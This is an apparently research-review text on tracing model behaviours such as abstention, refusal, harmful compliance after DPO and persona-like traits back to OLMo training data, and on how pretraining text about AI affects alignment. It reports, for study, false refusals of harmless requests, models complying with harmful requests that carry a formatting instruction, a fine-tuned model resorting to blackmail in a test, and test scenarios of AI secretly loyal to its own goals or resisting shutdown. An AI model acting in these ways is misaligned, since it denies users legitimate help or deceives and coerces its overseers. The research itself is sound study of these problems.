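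Examples chosen by the probe were less useful than the influential examples for changing how often the model abstained. Rewriting them to comply reduced abstention about as much, but rewriting them to abstain increased it only slightly. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because many of their answers already abstained.

Koh and Liang's extension predicts this advantage of rewriting. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new abstaining answers, keeping the model and curvature fixed, the scores of the bottom-ranked examples changed the most, going from negative to positive. Part of this shift occurs simply because the new answers closely resemble the target answers. Still, the scores may contain useful information even though deletion had weak effects.

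The experiments have not yet identified a small set of examples responsible for the models' abstention, but they also do not show that the abstention had no source in the fine-tuning data. An influence score estimates the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, which may not predict the effect of removing 1,600 examples and retraining from the base model. The other 62,400 examples may teach the same behavior, or the base model may already tend to abstain. The scores may also have missed the most important examples. Separating these possibilities would require removing whole categories of data, as other researchers have done with Olmo 3.

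The rankings seem to capture something that models share. The two sizes of OLMo 2 had 41.5 percent of their top-ranked examples in common, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. For the other three models, rewriting examples selected with the smallest model also generally worked better than rewriting random ones.

### Refusal in OLMo 2

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using 300 harmful requests to define the behavior. Because the fine-tuning data already contained safety examples, they concentrated on the early part of training, when safety was still improving. The table shows percentage scores on three of their benchmarks. WildJailbreak and HarmBench measure safe responses to harmful requests, and XSTest measures performance on harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

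| Edit | Examples edited | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 83.1 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 79.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 33.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to comply | Bottom-ranked | 47.1 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
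| Rewritten to comply | Random | 34.6 | 63.1 | 44.4 |
| Weight doubled | Top-ranked | 77.9 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 78.4 | 82.5 | 47.2 |

Rewriting the top-ranked answers as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by about 9 points but cut the XSTest score in half. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as a rise in false refusals and suggest that their 300 target requests were too broad. The drop depended on which requests the refusals were attached to, since the same refusal sentences had almost no effect when attached to random requests. This fits the evidence that refusal spreads to harmless requests that the model processes like harmful ones.

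The results of rewriting examples to comply are less clear. Rewriting random examples damaged safety on WildJailbreak almost as much as rewriting the top-ranked ones, so careful selection made little difference there. The XSTest score also fell to 25.2 when the top-ranked answers became compliant, which is hard to explain by more refusals. Perhaps the model learned to promise help without giving it, and the benchmark did not count this as an answer.

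## Preference data that weakened refusal in OLMo 2

Preference training with DPO barely changed OLMo 2's safety score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on these models, gives the 7-billion-parameter version a score of 94.6 on a group of safety tests after supervised fine-tuning and 93.7 after DPO. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 66.9 to 73.0 over the same stage. But these averages don't show that, after DPO, the model often complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report this failure in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire. The Allen Institute had released the preference data and the models from before and after DPO, so Xiao and Aranguri could look for the preference pairs responsible and retrain without them.

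### A formatting instruction that changes the answer

Each of these prompts combined a harmful request with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit or a tone. Xiao and Aranguri call the instruction a distractor because it doesn't change what the user wants. Before DPO, the model refused with or without the distractor. After DPO, it still refused the bare request but often complied when the distractor followed. For one request they print, compliance rose from 0 to 95 percent.

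They measured the behavior on 120 such requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 answers to each request and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge whether the answers were harmful. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It also appeared with more naturally worded requests, so it does not depend on the rigid format of the first set, where the instruction usually came at the end in parentheses.

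The harmful purpose is the same with and without the instruction, so the model's refusals depended on more than that purpose. Standard safety tests probably missed the difference because few of their requests include such an instruction.

### Ratings without a criterion for harm

This failure is less surprising given how the OLMo team built the preference data. Models drawn from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

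None of the four criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following) concerns harm. Suppose a harmful request includes a word limit, and each criterion is rated from 1 to 5. A refusal might get 1 for helpfulness, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 1 for instruction following, an average of 3. An answer that complies and stays within the limit might get 5, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.5. If these two answers are paired, DPO trains the model to prefer compliance to refusal.

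About a quarter of the prompts came from sets meant to improve instruction following, a goal that OLMo 2 adopted from the *Tulu 3* recipe. For the harmless prompts in these sets, an answer that follows the formatting instruction should usually be preferred, and the choice does not involve refusal.

### From two answers to a score

Xiao and Aranguri's method looks for preference pairs whose two answers differ in the same way as the model's answers before and after DPO. Let h(x, y) be the average of the model's activity at layer 20 over the tokens of answer y to prompt x. They always compute h with the SFT model, the version from before DPO, even for answers that the later model wrote. The behavior difference vector is

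$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left[h(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-h(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

where the sum runs over 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions. To find these, they had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and added one to three of 12 formatting instructions to each. They kept the requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with the instruction.

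Each preference pair j gets a datapoint difference vector, from its accepted answer y⁺ and its rejected answer y⁻. Its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$d_j=h(x_j,y_j^+)-h(x_j,y_j^-),\qquad \text{score}_j=\frac{b\cdot d_j}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Xiao and Aranguri computed it for all of the roughly 378,000 pairs and sorted the pairs from highest score to lowest.

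Suppose h has only two dimensions, where the first coordinate rises when an answer complies and the second rises when it follows the requested style. For one request, the DPO model's answer is at (6, 3) and the SFT model's refusal is at (1, 1), a difference of (5, 2). For another, the DPO model's answer is at (4, 5) and the SFT model's is at (1, 1), a difference of (3, 4). The average of the two differences is b = (4, 3), which has length 5.

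| Preference pair | d | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer complies in the requested style, rejected one refuses | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Both comply, accepted answer follows the style better | (0, 2) | (0 + 6) / (5 × 2) | 0.60 |
| Accepted answer refuses within the word limit, rejected one complies but exceeds it | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0 |
| Accepted answer refuses, rejected one complies in the requested style | (−3, −4) | (−12 − 12) / (5 × 5) | −0.96 |

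The pair in the second row scores 0.60 although it has nothing to do with refusal, so a high score alone doesn't show that a pair rewards harmful compliance. The score also doesn't measure how much the two answers differ, so a pair with d = (0.3, 0.4) would still score 0.96.

The real vectors have 4,096 coordinates, none with such a simple meaning, and the scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. Two random directions in that many dimensions would almost always score within 0.05 of zero. Activity vectors aren't random, but 0.59 is still a close match.

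Unlike influence functions, the method needs no gradients or curvature estimates. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives it some theoretical support by showing that simple probe-based scores are first-order approximations of an influence-function method. In that paper, the probe-based scores were also more than ten times faster to compute.

Xiao and Aranguri also tested whether b affects behavior. Adding it to the SFT model's activations at layer 20 made the model comply with many more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly any more that didn't. The SFT model could therefore produce this behavior before it saw any preference data, which suggests that DPO elicited the behavior rather than taught it from scratch.

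### Retraining on edited preferences

To test the ranking, the researchers edited the preference data, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and compared the resulting model with one retrained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more false refusals |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more false refusals, slightly worse at school mathematics |
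| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four generating models | 84% | No significant change in school mathematics |

The 63 percent reduction is the best evidence of what the pairs caused, because removing them adds nothing new to the data. The 30,000 pairs are about 8 percent of the set, and Xiao and Aranguri also removed equal numbers of pairs at random as a control. The reduction is large for an experiment of this kind. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* later tested similar methods on Olmo 3, with much less success.

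The larger effect of swapping does not mean that the pairs were more to blame than removal suggested. At the start of DPO, when the model still matches its frozen copy, a pair pushes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^+|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-|x)\right]$$

Removing the pair eliminates this push, while swapping the answers reverses it, so swapping changes the first step of training twice as much as removal does. Swapping also adds new training to refuse, just as rewriting answers added new training in the abstention experiments. The slight loss in mathematics suggests that some of the 30,000 pairs already had sensible labels.

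The 84 percent figure comes from a much larger edit. For each of the 20 generating models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its accepted answers fell among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair in which one of the four worst models had written either answer. If all 20 models contributed equally and each pair came from two different models, the share of pairs removed would be

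$$1-\frac{16\times15}{20\times19}\approx 0.37$$

or about 140,000 pairs, more than four times as many as in the first row of the table. They also tried four ways of ranking the pairs, each of which picked a different set of four models, and 84 percent is the result for the most effective set. So the figure is weak evidence that four particular models were the source of the problem.

The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with each of the 150 difference vectors and kept the highest similarity. This variant did better than averaging, which suggests that the behavior has several forms and that averaging obscures some of them.

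Xiao and Aranguri write that removal did not hurt performance on XSTest, but in their appendix they report a slight rise in false refusals after both removal and swapping. These changes may therefore have made the model a little more likely to refuse in general. They also checked that the improvement carried over to other formatting instructions, but with only 10 requests.

### The probe against a judge and a gradient method

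Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair from 0 to 100, and the difference was the pair's score. In the second, they adapted LESS, a gradient-based approximation of influence, to DPO. This method ranked pairs higher when their gradients aligned with those of 150 constructed pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred to a harmless one.

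Removing or swapping pairs chosen by any of the three rankings reduced the behavior, and at 30,000 pairs the probe's ranking reduced it most. In the smallest removal, of 3,000 pairs, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. This matters for diagnosis because a developer can read a few thousand of the responsible pairs but not 30,000. The result doesn't show how gradient methods in general compare with probes, since this one used LoRA training on 5 percent of the data and compressed its gradients.

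The probe took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor to rank the whole data set, at a cost of $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. Xiao and Aranguri had two models answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it, and GPT-5-mini scored the resulting 3.2 million answers. That is about four times as many as the judge scored to rank every pair. A smaller search might have been enough, and the gradient method relied on the same 150 requests. But for a single behavior, the judge may have been the cheapest method overall. The probe's advantage is greater when a developer already has examples of the behavior or wants to search several data sets for it.

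### What the top pairs had in common

In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The prompts asked for crude comedy, sexual fiction or mockery of real people, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The five lowest-ranked pairs had similar prompts, but the accepted answer was the refusal. At least one of those prompts, a request for sarcastic criticism of a television program, was harmless, so that pair rewarded a false refusal.

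The data therefore rewarded both compliance and refusal for the same kind of request, as one would expect when the rating scheme has no rule about harm. This conflict may also explain why false refusals rose slightly after editing, since removing the top pairs takes away rewards for compliance but leaves the rewards for refusal at the bottom of the ranking.

Training that rewarded compliance weakened the model's refusals selectively. The model kept refusing harmful requests on their own but learned an exception for those with a formatting instruction, which has no bearing on harm. This selectivity is stronger evidence that the refusals were superficial than the weakening alone, since enough training against almost any behavior will weaken it. The exception also extended beyond the subjects of the top pairs, for example to a request for help with deception in business. The refusals had looked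 reliable after supervised fine-tuning, but a pattern in data about style and instruction following weakened them.

It is less certain which part of the data made the formatting instruction matter. The harmful pairs may have done so on their own, because their prompts often contained such instructions. Harmless pairs may have contributed by rewarding the model for obeying formatting instructions in general, which could account for some of the 37 percent of the behavior that remained after removal. When Xiao and Aranguri asked the judge to rate instruction following as well as toxicity, its ranking worked no better. This suggests either that harmful compliance was the main thing to look for or that most of the toxic pairs already had detailed instructions. Retraining with the formatting instructions deleted from the harmful prompts, but with the same accepted and rejected answers, would help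 answer the question. If the instructions in those prompts created the exception, the new model should show a smaller difference between requests with and without them.

### Clustering prompts against training pairs

The ranking requires a known behavior, but Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviors without starting from one. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random preference pairs, and computed a separate difference vector for each prompt and each pair. They then filled a grid with the cosine similarities between the prompt vectors and the pair vectors, with one row per prompt and one column per pair. Finally, they reordered the rows and columns using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the variation within groups.

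Blocks of similar values in the grid corresponded to changes that DPO had made. One block reflected new formatting, and another reflected longer greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with. In one of these two blocks, the accepted answers in the training pairs complied, so the data reinforced what the model learned. In the other, the accepted answers refused and the rejected ones complied, so the pairs were meant to teach the opposite of what the model learned.

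Such pairs can be related to a behavior without having caused it. A pair with a strongly negative similarity is relevant but trains against the behavior, and the pairs that rewarded compliance may have outweighed it. If so, removing the pairs that rewarded refusal would make the model comply even more. A developer who searched the data for pairs about harmful requests without checking which answer was preferred might delete both kinds and lose some of the protection against harmful compliance.

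The harmful blocks included requests both with and without formatting instructions, so Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of the instructions.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted effects of preference data before training on it. They identified concepts in a model's internal activity that distinguished accepted from rejected answers, and used them to predict what DPO would strengthen or weaken. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by the company Goodfire, the predictions account for 90 percent of the variation in what models learned. To test the method, the researchers edited some of the training answers to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and the method traced this behavior to the edited data.

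They found that DPO on Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, as did the preference data from *Tulu 3*. Many of the pairs that caused this presented the request as fiction, and again the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the decline in safety to these pairs. This suggests that the problem was not unique to OLMo 2, although all three data sets come from Ai2 and were built with related recipes.

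The search also found a cluster of preference pairs about one absurd, crude fan-fiction scenario. In these pairs, the accepted response contained the scene and the rejected response was a refusal. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically, a change few developers would have thought to test for.

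## Which OLMo 3 behaviors disappear when data are removed

Removing 8 percent of OLMo 2's preference pairs eliminated most of one harmful behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to do the same for seven behaviors that OLMo 3 learns during supervised fine-tuning. They deleted the examples that seemed responsible for each behavior and retrained the model. Only refusal fell clearly more than when they deleted the same number of examples at random.

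### Seven behaviors in a small fine-tune

Rosser and Lee used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, as it stood after mid-training, on about 25,000 examples. These were roughly 1 percent of the data for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons in writing before it answers. The sample kept the original proportions of coding, mathematics, chat and other categories, but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

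They then picked seven behaviors that differed between the fine-tuned and mid-trained models. The fine-tuned model used more bold type and other structured formatting, presented both sides of a question, referred to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned toward liberal political answers, and gave answers friendlier to the Chinese government. It also told distressed users that their feelings were valid, and it refused potentially harmful requests while trying to redirect the user. For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

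The small fine-tune only partly trained the model to respond as an assistant. In a separate rating, 49 percent of its answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 14.5 percent for the mid-trained model and 98 percent for the fully fine-tuned model that Ai2 released.

### Four ways to score an example

One of the four scoring methods was EK-FAC, the approximate influence function that Luo and colleagues used for abstention. It took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.

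The second was a probe. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote some answers that strongly showed a behavior and others that showed its opposite. Logistic regression then found the direction w that best separated the model's internal activity on the two sets. The score of a training document x is

$$s_{\text{probe}}(x)=\frac{w^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu\bigr)$$

where h(x) is the average activity on the document and μ the average over all training documents.

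Rosser and Lee adapted the third method from Goodfire's work on preference pairs. A preference pair has two answers to compare, but a fine-tuning example has only one, so they compared two models on the same text. The score is

$$s_{\text{act}}(x)=\frac{v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert}\,\bigl(h_1(x)-h_0(x)\bigr),\qquad v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(h_1(q_k)-h_0(q_k)\bigr)$$

where h₀ is the activity of the mid-trained model, h₁ that of the fine-tuned model, and q₁ to q_K are questions that bring out the behavior. A document scores high if fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on it in the same direction as on those questions. If fine-tuning mostly made the model more like an assistant in general, v would be much the same for all seven behaviors, and the scores could hardly tell their sources apart.

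For the fourth method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every document and rated it from −5 to 5. In the prompt they print, which is for validating feelings, Rosser and Lee tell the model to ignore the document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. This could catch subtle influences, but a model that follows it may also rank a deferential answer about software above one that comforts a distressed user.

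### Only refusal could be removed

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10 percent of each ranking, and in a second round the top 25 percent. Removing any data can make the model act less like an assistant, and so less likely to show any of the behaviors. As they deleted more data in steps, both-sides answers became rarer at the same rate whether the examples were chosen at random or by the LLM judge.

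For six of the seven behaviors, targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion. The one apparent exception came from deleting the documents that the probe had picked for ethical frameworks. The retrained model then scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviors too, so this round of fine-tuning seems to have failed altogether.

The most surprising result is that deleting 2,500 documents, whichever method chose them, did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2 percent) combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Some of those 50 may have escaped deletion, though, and deleting them all by keyword would be a simple check.

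Refusal did fall, and the probe and the LLM judge were best at finding the examples responsible for it. The makeup of the data suggests why. In the full data set that Ettinger and colleagues describe, three safety datasets supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 examples, or 4 percent. A sample of 25,000 would contain about 1,000 of these safety examples, so a good ranking could place all of them in its top 10 percent.

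Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The six behaviors other than refusal still appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the whole sample. Refusal did not increase. When they added the top quarter of the judge's or the probe's ranking for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned at a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 percent of the ranking.

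These documents are therefore enough to produce refusal in a model that otherwise trains only on code. The experiment is a weaker test of the rankings, since a random quarter of the sample would also contain about 250 safety examples. It also cannot identify what the refusals depend on, because deleting or adding whole examples changes the harmful purposes, the alarming words and the stock apologies at once.

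Small effects could have gone unnoticed. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points for a behavior that appears in half of the answers, and it can reach 14 for the difference between two models. The fine-tune was also small. Ai2 trained on about 90 times as many examples and went through them twice, so its model had more opportunity to learn new behaviors. Filtering might work better on behaviors learned this way. It might also work worse, because the full data contain many more examples that could teach the same behavior.

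### A control with a known cause

The failures would mean little if the rankings never worked, so Rosser and Lee tested them on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice also begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, deleted half of the mixture according to each ranking, and retrained the model. GPT-4o then judged 100 answers to each of eight questions.

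| How they chose the 6,000 deleted documents | Risky documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each document | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

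The judge found nearly all of the risky advice, and the 163 pieces it missed were too few to cause any misaligned answers. EK-FAC did little better than chance at changing the model's behavior, although it removed slightly more risky documents than the activation method. Sampling error is too small to explain the 6-point difference between the two methods. The activation method may have removed more influential documents, or the two training runs may have differed by luck.

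The control makes it unlikely that the code was broken or that the judge could not recognize bad documents. But it was a much easier task, because half of the documents caused the misbehavior, and those documents all came from one source and had flaws a reader can see. *GhostBusters* (2026), a follow-up by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, likewise notes that LLM judges can work well when the behavior is obvious in the documents, but that finding the source is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. Of the seven Olmo behaviors, refusal is the most like the control, because its examples form a distinct block of data.

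### A thin signal or a ready-made persona

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the other six. The first is that fine-tuning teaches the behaviors, but each example contributes so little that no small group of them is responsible. The second is that the mid-trained model can already write as one or more assistant characters, called personas, that have these behaviors, and fine-tuning only makes it adopt such a persona more consistently. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly describes alignment training as selecting a default assistant from the personas a pretrained model can simulate.

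An invented example shows how a persona could defeat filtering. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the writer of an answer is an assistant instead of some other kind of writer, and each training example is 1 percent likelier to come from an assistant. If the model updated these odds by Bayes' rule, 1,000 examples would multiply them by

$$1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$$

and raise the probability of an assistant to 99.5 percent. With 900 examples, it would be 98.7 percent. If assistants present both sides in 80 percent of their answers and other writers in 10 percent, deleting a tenth of the data lowers the rate of both-sides answers only from 79.7 to 79.1 percent. It makes no difference which tenth the developer deletes, and none of the examples need to concern a disputed question.

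The signal in this example is also spread thinly over the data, so the two explanations overlap. They differ mainly on whether the model could already produce the behavior before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that the success of training on code doesn't settle this, because coding answers could either weakly teach each behavior or elicit an assistant persona the model already had.

The researchers looked for the behaviors in the mid-trained model by starting its reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, by counting only its answers that were usable replies from an assistant. The table shows how much these checks narrowed the gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models, along with the earlier results.

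| Behavior | Fell clearly more than under random deletion | Appeared after training on code | Gap between the models after the two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly answers | No | Yes | Smaller, and for some behaviors gone |
| Bold formatting | No | Yes, but weaker | Still clear |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but weaker | Still clear |
| Refusal | Yes | No | Still clear |

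The persona explanation does well for the four behaviors in the first row. Some of the evidence is thin, however, because only 4 to 30 of the mid-trained model's 100 answers per behavior counted as usable.

In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off the released fine-tuned model's answers just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model finish them. The mid-trained model produced most of the behaviors, except refusal and validating feelings. Here too it had help, because the text it continued came from a model that already had the behavior.

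The experiments with opening words suggest a weaker conclusion than Rosser and Lee's, which is that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse. In those experiments, the released Olmo 3 base model already refused many unsafe prompts, and the effect of "Okay" depended on the spacing before the word. The failure of one form of "Okay" in Rosser and Lee's test therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't refuse. The safety examples may have taught it when to refuse, or made it refuse more reliably.

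Refusal is also hard to reconcile with the persona explanation. If fine-tuning on code selects an assistant persona the model already has, and assistants typically refuse harmful requests, then refusal should have appeared with the other behaviors. Either the mid-trained model had several assistant personas, some of which did not refuse, or its behaviors are less closely linked than the explanation implies.

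### Training from an earlier checkpoint

Rosser and Lee tested whether mid-training had supplied the persona by fine-tuning a copy of Olmo 3 from before that stage. If so, fine-tuning would have to teach this copy the behaviors, and filtering should work better. The earlier copy gave usable assistant answers only 0.6 percent of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model had received, it acted as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors.

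The results moved slightly in the predicted direction. Training on a narrow part of the data now fell further short of training on the whole sample. The researchers repeated filtering only for both-sides answers and validating feelings. It was somewhat more effective than before, most of all for validating feelings when they removed 10 percent of the data. Even this improvement may overstate the effect on the behaviors themselves, since models that showed less of a behavior often also scored lower as assistants.

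Mid-training therefore seems to make the assistant easier to elicit, but the earlier copy may also have been trained on assistant-like text. To choose web pages for pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained a quality classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times. This could have favored pages that read like a chatbot's answers, though nobody has tested whether it gave the model any of the seven behaviors.

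Judging by the mid-trained model, fine-tuning seemed to teach OLMo 3 to validate feelings, but filtering the data did not remove the behavior. A behavior can therefore be new to a model without depending on a small set of examples. Expressions of sympathy much milder than "your feelings are valid" may be enough to teach validation, and these could be common in ordinary chat data.

Bhalla and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a taught behavior can persist despite filtering, because they put the source of the behaviors in the data themselves. They edited a small part of a model's fine-tuning and preference data to teach it unwanted traits, then tried several ways to prevent the model from learning them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than for others.

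### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Developers can also keep an example and change its answer. Rosser and Lee did this for bold formatting, the easiest of the seven behaviors to find in the data. They deleted every bold mark from the training documents, but the retrained model used bold in as large a share of its answers as before.

Neither explanation accounts for this easily. Even if the mid-trained model already tended to write in bold, the edited answers trained it to write plain text where bold had been. However, the edit left in lists, headings and other features of a typical chatbot answer, and the model may have learned earlier to use bold with them. The result is still so unexpected that someone should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

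In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a larger change to the answers removed two traits. The team fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits did not persist when the team used Olmo 3's original answers instead. The prompts and base model were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers.

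To narrow down the source, the team then picked out the 734 prompts for which at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's stopped the model from doubting the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

After deletion, the model's answers to such prompts depend on what it learns from the remaining data, which here still came from Gemini. Replacement, like rewriting the answers in the abstention experiments, also gives the model examples of a different behavior.

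It is unclear why a trait can persist after the answers that show it are deleted. Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining answers may point to a persona that has the trait or contain milder versions of it that the filter missed. A single "Gemini" persona is unlikely to be the explanation, because the traits responded differently. A third trait, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model had written the answers.

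The same work makes subliminal learning less likely as a version of the thin-signal explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even when those answers are unrelated to it. It requires the two models to share their starting weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Olmo 3 also learned from the answers of unrelated models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1.

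One of the seven behaviors, giving answers more favorable to the Chinese government, may nevertheless come from these two Chinese models. Ettinger and colleagues had filtered out reasoning with too many signs of Chinese political values, but Rosser and Lee's model still gave such answers, even after training on code alone. Replacing the coding answers in the training data with ones from another developer's model would test whether they caused the behavior. If the behavior remained, the mid-trained model probably already had it, perhaps from the QwQ reasoning traces that made up almost 2 percent of its mid-training data.

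## Pretraining text about AI and later alignment

Some of the behaviors that survived data filtering in Olmo 3 may come from an assistant persona that the model could already imitate before fine-tuning. If so, the model must have learned how an AI assistant acts from earlier training text. People write a great deal about AI, in news stories, novels and essays on its dangers, and models are trained on much of this text before any safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects later behavior by varying how it portrayed AI and training a new model on each version.

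An AI is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if, for example, it deceives them or resists shutdown. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes misaligned AI, the model might learn to predict such behavior from any AI, and then produce it when told that it is one. This concern is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Four versions of the pretraining text

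Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The baseline model trained on the unmodified text. For a second model, the researchers removed documents that matched terms such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents this way and repeated others to replace them. For the last two models, they kept the original text and added about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems acting either badly or well.

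The researchers based these documents on test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 read essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For each action in each question, other language models then wrote roughly 2,800 documents, in forms such as research papers, news articles and film summaries. Each document explained why the AI chose that action and rejected the other. Another 1,503 test questions came from an AI safety textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for these.

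All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely modeled on Olmo 3's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent, where random guessing would give 50. It also includes versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in mid-training, or only in an additional billion tokens at the end. The scores after post-training are for models told "You are an AI assistant."

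| Change to the text | Article questions, before post-training | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
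| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

Adding documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 44.7 to 9.2 percent. After identical post-training, the gap from the baseline was still 29 percentage points. On this test, a safety tendency can depend on pretraining text used before any safety training.

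The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training raised the score by only 6 points, to about the level of guessing, and made no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 14 points less often than the baseline, and it also chose it less often under the three other system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried. They conclude that the effects of pretraining persist, but the effects of documents about misaligned AI persisted only when the documents were added late, and the remaining difference was then about 6 points.

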